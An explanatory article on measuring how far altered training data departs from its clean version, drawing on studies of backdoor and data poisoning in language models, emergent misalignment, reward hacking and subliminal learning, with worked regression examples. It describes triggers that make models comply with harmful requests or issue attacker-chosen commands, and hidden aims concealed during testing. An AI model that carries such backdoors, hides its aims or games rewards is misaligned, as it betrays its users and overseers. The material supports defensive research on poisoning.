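# Measuring How Far a Training Dataset Departs from Its Clean Version

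## The clean dataset, the altered dataset and the change in the model

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which make up its training data. If somebody changes a few of these examples, by accident or on purpose, the trained model may behave differently. It would be useful to know how differently without training the model twice, and this requires a way to measure how far the altered dataset is from the one the developer would otherwise have had. There is no standard measure. The options range from a count of the changed examples to statistical distances and estimates of how strongly each example influences the model.

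A model is a formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the training examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on a passage is high if it gave low probability to the tokens that came next. Each training passage therefore shifts the parameters in a direction that makes that passage more probable, and an altered example can affect the model only through these shifts.

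Language models usually go through at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset chosen to teach a particular task or good conduct, such as prompts paired with good answers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Nobody reads that much text, and in most cases no single organisation controls all its sources.

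Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a dataset. The definition in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers people who post online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. But data is often altered without an attacker. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists curators' errors alongside poisoning among the causes of contamination. A measure of the departure should give the same result for the same changes, whether or not they were deliberate.

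A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test detectors. Some of these models refused harmful requests as usual but answered them when the prompt contained a certain short word. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguished backdoors, where the attacker must also get the trigger into an input after training, from poisoning that works through the training data alone. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice. OATML, an Oxford research group, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the same small number of documents can backdoor both a small model and one twenty times its size. This may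 be partly because almost none of the clean data contains a rare trigger.

### The altered data as a mixture

The usual notation goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 described contaminated data as a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean examples, Q is the distribution of altered ones, and ε is the altered fraction. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes the sampling process behind the formula. Each row is independently an outlier with probability ε. Outliers are drawn from Q, and all other rows are drawn from P.

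The altered dataset follows the whole mixture, and Q describes only the altered part of it. This distinction affects any measure of distance. If every poisoned document is unlike anything in the clean data, P and Q have nothing in common, but P and the mixture are still almost the same distribution when ε is tiny.

The same idea applies row by row to a real dataset, which is a finite list. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) makes a contaminated copy of a clean dataset by replacing each row, with fixed probability ε, by a draw from Q. The two datasets differ only in the replaced rows, whose number varies by chance. With 1,000 rows and ε = 0.01, it is ten on average, give or take about three. The analysis also covers a version that fixes the number in advance.

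Huber's formula describes a fairly weak attacker who adds examples without looking at the rest. It is the most restrictive of the five contamination models that the 2019 paper compares. Kamath mostly works with a stronger attacker, who inspects all n clean examples and then replaces any εn of them with anything. That attacker can remove the examples that mattered most, so that the remaining clean examples are no longer a fair sample from P. The formula fits pure deletion even less well, because removing every document on one subject, for example, adds no new examples for Q to describe. The mixture is a good shorthand for insertions and random replacements but only a rough one for other changes.

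### What there is to compare with

The clean counterpart of an altered dataset is the dataset as it would have been without the alteration. Its availability varies a lot, and a measure that is easy to compute with the counterpart may be useless without it.

Researchers who alter a dataset themselves still have the clean version. Hughes and colleagues know exactly which examples they poisoned and can train on the rest. A company is in the same position if it keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes companies that keep such a record from those that don't, and its author suspects that frontier AI companies currently don't. A partial measure that takes less effort is to use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data does.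 Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset providers publish hashes so that downloaders can check whether the data they received has been changed, though a mismatch doesn't show how much.

In other cases there is only a trusted reference set, a smaller or older collection from a similar source. Many published defences against backdoors assume access to such a set or to a model of the same family that is known to be clean. But a reference set also differs from the altered dataset for reasons unrelated to the alteration: it covers other topics, comes from another year or has different formatting. Any distance between the two includes both the alteration and these ordinary differences, and when ε is one percent or less, the ordinary differences can easily be the larger part.

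Sometimes no clean version of the dataset exists. For a web crawl, the clean version would be the crawl as it would have been without the attacker's posts, and nobody has stored that. An outside auditor may also lack the altered dataset. Few developers of foundation models publish key details of their data sources, and Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before the audit. Under these conditions, an auditor has to start from the model itself or from assumptions about what normal data looks like.

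### Comparing two models

A measure of the data is supposed to predict behaviour change, which is the difference in some stated, measured behaviour between a model trained on the altered dataset and a model trained in the same way on the clean counterpart.

The two models must be trained in the same way because the same data can affect different learners differently. The simplest learner estimates a single number, such as an average. Kamath observes that changing one data point can shift the mean arbitrarily far, while the median of well-behaved data hardly moves. Neural networks differ from each other in more complicated ways, so the two models need the same starting point, settings and, ideally, random seed.

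Studies of poisoning often report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. This number is hard to interpret on its own. If a poisoned model complies with 30% of harmful requests when the trigger is present, and a clean model does the same on the same prompts, the poisoning has not increased compliance. Hughes and colleagues therefore train a matched clean control for every configuration, on the same data minus the poisoned examples, and measure the attack success rate with and without the trigger.

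Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for fine-tuning in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, concerns emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They used eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, and had other language models score eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. One reason to distrust raw misbehaviour rates is that earlier work found they change when a different judge grades the same answers or when the threshold for "misaligned" changes. Another is that fine-tuning can make a model less capable, and confused answers can look like misaligned ones.

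Then there are base rates. Before any fine-tuning, the models in EMERGE already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on deception. A model that starts at 0.70 can't rise by 0.40, however bad the data. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide the rise by the room that was left for it:

shift = (new rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

Suppose a model deceives on 60% of prompts before fine-tuning and on 80% afterwards. The rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 40, so the shift is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now misbehaves on every prompt, and a negative value means it misbehaves less often than before.

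The formula turns small raw rises near the ceiling into large shifts, and it treats falls differently from rises, so a fall from 0.9 to zero comes out as −9. Domingues and colleagues also publish the raw differences, which seems right. Their base rate comes from the model before fine-tuning, whereas behaviour change as defined above needs a model that received clean data in the same way. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they address this by fine-tuning a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and seed. These controls hardly shifted. They could train each combination of model and dataset only once, so their error bars leave out variation between seeds, and a very small shift could be noise.

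Stating which behaviour was measured matters as much as stating the baseline. The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions, scored by counting the model's bad answers. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on this test but a shift of 0.18 on discrimination, and training on wrong mathematics also gave 0.00 but a shift of 0.31 on deception. The test tracks the overall amount of misbehaviour quite well, but a measure of the data that predicted the test's results perfectly could still miss the behaviour someone was worried about.

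### The "mass" of a poison

In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked for a proper measure after an experiment puzzled them. They fine-tuned several models on ordinary-looking instruction data with a hidden slant in favour of a person, a country or a religion, and the models picked up the slant. They then tried to clean the data in different ways. In one attempt, they told a filtering model exactly what the attack was and had it delete every example that looked suspicious on any of three readings. In another, they had a model reword every answer. Neither stopped the effect. They concluded that they didn't know what the poison was, meaning that they couldn't locate it in the data.

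They propose describing poisoning with two quantities: the poison's "mass", which is how far the dataset deviates from a standard training dataset, and the sophistication of the attack's objective, which is how hard it is to train into a model. It is presumably easy to make a model print gibberish at a trigger word, and hard to make it pursue a hidden aim, conceal this during testing and pass the aim on to its successors. Their main question is whether harder objectives need more mass, and they say nobody can predict the smallest mass needed for any given objective. They therefore ask the field to agree on a verifiable definition of mass, with a standard unit if there is one, and then to work on a measure of difficulty.

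Mass can't be the altered fraction, ε, because one of the paper's examples of a low-mass poison is a covert dataset in which 100% of the examples carry the slant. There ε equals 1, its maximum, so the mass is low only if it also reflects how little each example departs from normal text. The phrase "standard training dataset" also needs a more precise definition, since two unpoisoned datasets deviate from each other. Where a clean counterpart exists, it is a better-defined baseline.

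A commenter on the post by Draganov and colleagues objected to the other half of the scheme, arguing that difficulty depends on what the model can already do as well as on the objective. No amount of poison, however clever, will make a model scheme if it is incapable of scheming. This seems correct, and it implies that the mass of poison an objective requires also depends on the model. Even a perfect measure of the data could therefore not predict the poison's effect unless the model was specified. EMERGE supports the general point that the model matters, though not the specific one about capability. With the same thirteen datasets and the same training procedure, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, to 0.001 for the least, Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached less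 of the Qwen model's unusual architecture.

### Four tests for a measure

A useful measure of the departure from the clean version should pass four tests.

1. It predicts behaviour change. Of two alterations, the one with the larger value should usually produce the larger difference between the trained models.
2. It gives harmless edits a small value. Rewording every answer changes nearly every line of a dataset, and in the experiment of Draganov and colleagues it left the models' slant in place. A measure that reacted strongly to wording would report an enormous change there.
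3. Someone can compute it at scale, which for pretraining means trillions of tokens.
4. It holds up when someone is trying to fool it. A measure can work well on accidental errors and on last year's attacks and still fail against a person who knows the formula and picks alterations that score low.

The fourth is the easiest for researchers to skip. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that whoever proposes any defence should also try to break it. They note that this is slow, and that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an attack their inventors hadn't foreseen.

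A measure that does well on one test can do badly on another. Training both models and comparing them passes the prediction test by definition, since the result is the behaviour change itself. But it requires the clean counterpart and a second training run, which isn't feasible for a large pretrained model. Counting altered examples takes almost no work once somebody knows which ones they are, but it can miss nearly everything that matters about them.

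### A regression with 1,000 rows

An example small enough to solve by hand makes the differences between measures easier to see. The toy regression has 1,000 rows. Each row has two input features, x = (x₁, x₂), and a target y. In the clean dataset every row is the same, with x = (1, 0) and y = 0. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept, and training picks the two weights that minimise

Σ(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + 10(w₁² + w₂²)

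The sum is the ordinary least-squares loss over all the rows. The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Its strength is fixed at 10, regardless of the number of rows. The penalty also determines w₂, which the clean data alone would not determine because x₂ is zero in every row. On the clean dataset, both weights and all predictions are zero.

Each of three edits changes the same ten rows. Edit A sets them to x = (1, 1) and y = 1. Edit B sets them to x = (1, 1) and leaves y at 0. Edit C leaves x at (1, 0) and sets y to 1. The second feature acts as a trigger. It is 0 in all the clean data, and an attacker can set it to 1 at test time.

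For Edit A, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations, 1010w₁ + 10w₂ = 10 and 10w₁ + 20w₂ = 10. The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.005 and w₂ ≈ 0.498. Edit C needs only one equation, 1010w₁ = 10.

| Edit | The ten changed rows | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | x = (1, 1), y = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.4975 | 0.0050 | 0.502 |
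| B | x = (1, 1), y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | x = (1, 0), y = 1 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Edit A is a backdoor. When the trigger is on, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.502. Edit B puts the same trigger into the same number of rows but has no effect, because the targets still agree with the clean model's predictions. Edit C changes as many targets as A, but raises every prediction with x₁ = 1 by only 0.0099, because 990 unchanged rows with identical inputs keep the fit close to the original targets. In edit A, only the penalty limits the second weight, because the clean data don't constrain it.

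The altered fraction is 0.01 in all three cases, but changing the inputs alone has no effect, changing the targets alone has a tiny effect, and changing both has an effect about fifty times larger than changing the targets alone. Someone who tested the trained models only on ordinary inputs, x = (1, 0), would rank the edits wrongly, because C moves the prediction on those inputs twice as far as A does.

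## Counting altered examples

A measure that only counts rows can't distinguish between the three edits of the toy regression. Most studies still start with a count, because it needs neither a model nor a training run. They describe an attack by the number of altered examples or by their percentage of the dataset. The choice matters a great deal for large language models, because a fixed batch of altered documents should have less effect as the dataset grows if the effect depends on the percentage, but not if it depends on the number.

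### Examples, tokens and edits

If k of the N examples in a dataset are altered, the altered fraction is ε = k/N. Both k and ε depend on whether the unit counted is an example, a token or a document. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten altered ones, which taught the models to insert a chosen name, place or year into their answers on one kind of task. The altered examples were about 1% of all examples but, because they were longer, 1.8% of the training tokens in a typical configuration (about 3,000 of 171,000). The two fractions can differ far more in a web crawl, where a two-line comment and a whole book may each be one document.

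The edit distance between two datasets is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, it is easy to calculate. Suppose the clean counterpart has N₀ examples, the altered dataset has N₁, and they have s examples in common, with duplicates matched one for one. Then

edit distance = max(N₀, N₁) − s

Another convention counts a replacement as a deletion plus an insertion, which gives a distance of N₀ + N₁ − 2s. For each edit of the toy regression, N₀ and N₁ are both 1,000 and s is 990, so the distance is 20 under this convention and 10 under the other. Anyone comparing published distances has to check which convention each paper uses.

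A computer can find s by hashing every example in both datasets and matching the hashes. The work grows in proportion to the amount of data, so it is feasible even for trillions of tokens. This method requires the clean dataset, so an investigator who doesn't have it has to guess k.

Unlike inspecting the altered dataset for bad examples, edit distance counts deletions. If somebody removes ten rows from a clean dataset of 1,000, the edit distance is 10, but an inspector who has only the remaining 990 rows will find nothing to count because they are all genuine.

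One can also count edits inside each example, in tokens or characters. In the toy regression, edit A changes two numbers per row, and edits B and C change one each. This finer count does rank A highest, but it gives B and C the same score even though B has no effect. The results are worse with text, because harmlessly rewording every answer produces a huge edit distance, and adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but can reverse what the sentence teaches.

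### Percentages and absolute numbers

For a long time, researchers usually stated an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on image classifiers and found that percentage budgets don't allow a fair comparison across datasets of different sizes. Researchers studying language models still assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of planted text. If an attack's success depends on this share, large models are fairly safe, because few attackers could plant that much text.

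OATML, working with the UK's AISI, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions, tested this assumption. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team put 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random positions in each dataset. It trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of altered documents with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

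The altered documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when the tokens in a text are improbable, and the text was already visibly broken at a rise of 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the backdoor failed at every size with 100.

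The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The altered fraction was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, but the effect hardly changed. Models of all sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after a similar number of altered documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, so the growth in model size might by chance have offset the growing dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data help address this, because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed, and they gave similar results. But they cover only a fourfold range, so the evidence that the amount of clean data makes no difference for a given model is weaker than the headline twentyfold figure suggests.

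A further pretraining experiment varied the fraction of altered examples more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many altered examples the model had trained on so far.

The arrangement of the altered examples also had some effect. A model trains on batches, which are groups of examples used for a single update of its parameters. When altered examples made up half of a batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor than when they made up a tenth. The team suspects that the model must go through a certain number of successive updates that include altered data, so each altered example contributes less when they are packed into a few batches. This only happened when a batch held many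 altered examples, which is unlikely if an attacker scatters documents across the web.

### The same result in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, altered examples can easily make up a noticeable share of the dataset. OATML fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of altered examples determined the success rate, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Each result comes from five runs.

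The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For a backdoor that switches the answer to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team ran most of the 100,000-example tests only once because of their cost, so the exact threshold at that size is uncertain.

The team also fitted a formula to the Llama results. If S is the success rate, k the number of altered examples and N the size of the dataset, the fit is

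S = 0.86 · N^(−0.86^k)

To hold S steady as N grows, 0.86^k · ln N must stay constant, so k grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of N. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln N from 6.9 to 11.5, so k has to rise by only ln(11.5/6.9)/0.15, or between three and four examples. For pretraining on Pythia, the fitted formula doesn't contain N. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is weak evidence outside the range of the experiments. It does show that the dependence on dataset size was weak within that range.

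"Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of the count, as long as the training procedure stays the same. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of altered examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell by a factor of sixteen. The order of the examples also matters. When all the altered examples came at the start of fine-tuning on Llama, a long stretch of clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. Neither the count nor the edit distance reflects this order, and an attacker who controls only the data usually can't choose it.

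### Results that don't fit a constant number

A hidden slant behaved differently from these backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer*, the paper behind the proposal to measure a poison's "mass", Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open-weight Google model, on mixtures of clean answers and answers covertly slanted in favour of Catholicism, with no trigger. They then measured how often the model named Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion in fifty different wordings. A dataset of 2,000 altered and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 altered and 6,000 clean, so doubling the count at a fixed fraction of 40% gained nothing. The paper contrasts this with the near-constant number from pretraining.

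The evidence here is weaker than for the backdoors. The two datasets differ in size by only a factor of two, and because of computing costs, the paper tested significance only on results pooled over many runs. Other results from the same experiment cast doubt on both the count and the fraction as measures. Two datasets each had 5,000 examples, all altered, and differed only in how open-ended their prompts were. The model named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on the very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on the moderately open-ended ones.

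Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behaviour. They pretrained models of three sizes, then put them through several rounds of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent issue a command the attacker chose. One version used a trigger that turns up in ordinary work, and the other used a rare string of symbols. The altered documents made up 0.1% of the same 100-billion-token dataset in every case, so the number of altered documents was also roughly constant.

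| Parameters | Success with the ordinary trigger | Success with the rare trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

These are averages over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. Success rose with model size for both triggers, and for the largest model the two triggers were more than eighty points apart. The quantity of altered data can't explain any of the differences in this table. Results also varied widely between seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, one run with the ordinary trigger was above 80% and another was below 25%, with the same fraction of altered data and the same training procedure.

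The percentages look high partly because Hu and colleagues let the agent try each task 32 times and count a success if the command appears at least once. Averaged over single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. They also tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, so the gap between the columns isn't due to the trigger alone.

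With fewer altered documents, the effect of the rare trigger became erratic. At 50,000 documents, it succeeded on 0.6% of tasks in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one, and 0.8% in the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. At 2,500 documents, the largest model's rate was 1.4%, higher than at 50,000. All of these lower-rate runs used a single seed, and results varied enough between seeds at the 0.1% rate that each run is weak evidence on its own. The runs with 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish, gave 0% every time.

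This is compatible with OATML's pretraining result, because the two experiments measured different behaviours at different stages of training. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and OATML measured it straight after pretraining, whereas the agents had to retain a specific command through several rounds of clean training. When OATML fine-tuned its own German-switching models to answer in English, the success rate fell to nearly zero on Pythia and below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of altered examples needed may well be nearly constant for a given behaviour and training procedure, but it is not always 250.

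The content of the altered examples makes a large difference to attack success, even when the behaviour, the model and the budget are fixed. Sun and colleagues used ten altered examples in sixteen configurations, which varied what the model should insert and how often. The attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and configurations. The most susceptible model reached 91.5% in its best configuration. Mistral-7B, the least susceptible, averaged 25.9% and reached 57.1% at most. Model size was not consistently related to success in these experiments, unlike in those of Hu and colleagues.

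### Count and fraction in the toy regression

The toy regression suggests why a backdoor might depend on the count of altered rows and a broad slant on the fraction. Adding another 1,000 clean rows to the dataset with 990 clean and ten altered rows lowers the altered fraction from 1% to 0.5%. With edit A, the backdoor, the equations become 2010w₁ + 10w₂ = 10 and 10w₁ + 20w₂ = 10. These give w₁ ≈ 0.0025 and w₂ ≈ 0.4988, so the prediction with the trigger on is 0.501, almost unchanged. With edit C, the equation becomes 2010w₁ = 10, and the effect halves.

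| Dataset | Altered fraction | Edit A: prediction on (1, 1) | Edit C: prediction on (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 altered, 990 clean | 1% | 0.502 | 0.0099 |
| 10 altered, 1,990 clean | 0.5% | 0.501 | 0.0050 |
| 20 altered, 1,980 clean | 1% | 0.668 | 0.0100 |

The last row doubles both kinds of data, so the fraction returns to 1%. Edit C's effect returns to its original value, but Edit A's rises to 0.668 because there are now twenty altered examples.

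In edit C, where all the inputs are identical, the fitted value is close to the average target, which equals the altered fraction ε. The exact value is k/(N + 10), which is nearly ε for a large dataset. In edit A, where only the penalty limits w₂, the weight is close to k/(k + 10) for a large dataset, which does not depend on N. The weight is about 0.5 with 10 altered rows, 0.67 with 20 and 0.91 with 100. Clean examples of the same kind counteract a broad shift, but a rare feature has no clean examples to counteract it.

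This toy example illustrates the effect but doesn't prove that it occurs in language models. The result also depends on keeping the penalty at 10 however many rows there are. If the penalty grew in proportion to the dataset, it would be 20 for 2,000 rows, and ten altered rows would move the prediction with the trigger on to only 0.34. The backdoor would then depend on the fraction of altered rows as well. Language-model training has no single term that corresponds to this penalty, so we can't tell from the toy example which case is closer to reality.

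This explanation fits two of the experiments. The gibberish backdoor used a trigger that hardly occurs in clean text, and its effect depended on the number of altered documents. The slant towards Catholicism had no trigger, so clean answers to general questions could counteract it, and the fraction of altered examples seemed to matter. The explanation fits the results for the agents less well. Clean data should have counteracted the rare string least, yet the ordinary trigger was much more effective.

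### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the toy example, adding clean rows never strengthens the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data does strengthen a backdoor, and where the backdoor doesn't appear without it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German words. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, without the German instruction.

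The new model never answered in German. But when Clarke and colleagues mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting model answered 72.0% of Michael's everyday questions in German and answered everybody else in English. Lists of numbers can carry such a habit through subliminal learning, an effect known from earlier work in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the content is unrelated to the trait.

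More clean data also means more training steps, which could have been the cause. To check, they trained on the 5,000 altered lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 altered lists and no clean ones, it never exceeded 4.0%. Repetition wasn't necessary either, since one pass over 50,000 altered and a million clean lists gave 84.0%. Ten passes over 5,000 altered and 100,000 clean lists gave 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs. So it may be better to count how many times a model trains on altered examples than how many distinct ones there are.

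At a fixed dataset size, the effect can rise and then fall as the fraction of altered examples grows. Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the altered share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no altered lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were altered, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs, with newly generated data, gave a rate of only 36.7% at the same fraction and peaked when 35% of the lists were altered. The rise and fall appeared both times, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain. Any measure that always increases with ε would rank the fully altered dataset as the worst, even though it had no effect on the model's language.

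### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether the effect occurs outside subliminal learning. In one experiment, the altered examples were 600 requests for a bird's name, answered with 19th-century names no longer in use. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can make a model talk like somebody from that century. In another experiment, the altered examples showed reward hacking, in which a model exploits a task's stated criterion and neglects its purpose. These examples came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly requests the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it without the request. The last experiment used a small image classifier and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The altered examples were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7.

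| Behaviour, with the trigger present | Altered examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German answers | 0% (5,000 altered) | 72.0% (100,000 clean added) |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% (600 altered) | 71.9% (20,000 clean added) |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% (970 altered) | 15.7% (194 altered, 776 clean) |
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 | 9.8% (500 altered) | 60.5% (9,000 clean added) |

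The bird-name figures are probably too high, because the language model that judged whether each answer showed the persona was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had marked as positive, from runs on a different open-weight model, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The rise is too large for that correction to remove. A control with 100 altered examples instead of 600, but the same total number of examples and steps, reached only 7.7%, so the clean names can't produce the effect on their own.

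The reward-hacking result is smaller but more worrying, because the training data contained only low-stakes cheating, yet the model showed broad misalignment, such as giving dangerous advice. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed at about that level in all mixtures. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture with the stronger effect had fewer altered examples than the set without clean data. Each published rate is the highest that run reached at any epoch, which inflates the rates slightly.

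The digit experiment has the most runs, twenty for each setting, and a helpful control. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled images of other digits instead of clean 0s to 4s, the rate fell to 6.2%. The number of training steps was fixed, so adding clean images reduced how often the classifier trained on each altered one from about 38 times to about eight, yet it learned the backdoor better.

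### What the effect needs

The altered examples must have a trigger that the clean ones lack. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, and the rate fell to 0% in every version, including those where it had exceeded 90%.

The clean examples must also resemble the altered ones. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to zero. In the bird-name experiment, general instruction data also had no effect, while modern names for the same birds worked best. A looser resemblance was enough for some effect in the reward-hacking experiment, where closely matching tasks gave 15.7% misaligned answers and a common set of general instructions gave 9.7%. Mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no more than the altered examples alone.

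The backdoor also requires a minimum number of altered lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from 500 altered lists but not from 400. Near this minimum, adding clean lists weakens the backdoor, as expected. With 500 altered lists, two runs reached 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. The decline began when batches averaged less than one altered list. This may reflect the same dependence on batches that OATML observed when each batch held too many altered examples.

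With enough altered examples, a model can learn the backdoor without any clean ones. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 altered lists alone and reached 100% with 200,000. The same model never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters. The effect appeared only with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unknown whether anything similar happens in pretraining or in much larger models.

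### A ridge regression with a task and a trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has the same form as the toy regression. One feature stands for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other for the trigger. The two always occur together in the altered data, so the data can't show which one causes the German. The penalty is lower when the regression attributes the trait to the feature that can account for it with the smaller weight. That feature is the task, because it is prominent in every example, while the trigger is only a name. The model answers everyday questions normally because they don't contain the task. Clean examples with the task but without the trait rule out this solution, so the regression attributes the trait to the trigger instead.

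If k is the number of altered examples and n the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that ends up on the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

Here a and c measure, in units of examples, how strongly the penalty discourages linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. The number q is the similarity between the clean and altered tasks, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with k = 5,000, L is 0.03 without clean data and rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03.

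Edit A of the toy regression is a special case. Its features have equal strength, so a and c are both 10, and with k = 10, n = 990 and q = 1 the formula gives 1/2.01 = 0.4975, which equals the weight w₂ found earlier. What adding clean data does to the behaviour depends on where one measures it. Training on the ten altered rows alone makes both weights 1/3, so the prediction is 0.667 on (1, 1), where task and trigger occur together, and 0.333 on (0, 1), where the trigger occurs without the task. Adding the 990 clean rows weakens the behaviour on inputs like the training data, lowering the first prediction to 0.502, and strengthens it everywhere else, raising the second to 0.498.

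The digit classifier behaved in a similar way. Even without clean data, it almost always read patched digits from 0 to 4, the kind that had been altered, as 7. But it also read 83.5% of the unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so it had mostly learned to call these digits 7 with or without the patch. Adding clean images corrected this, and the patch then began to produce a 7 on digits that had never carried it in training.

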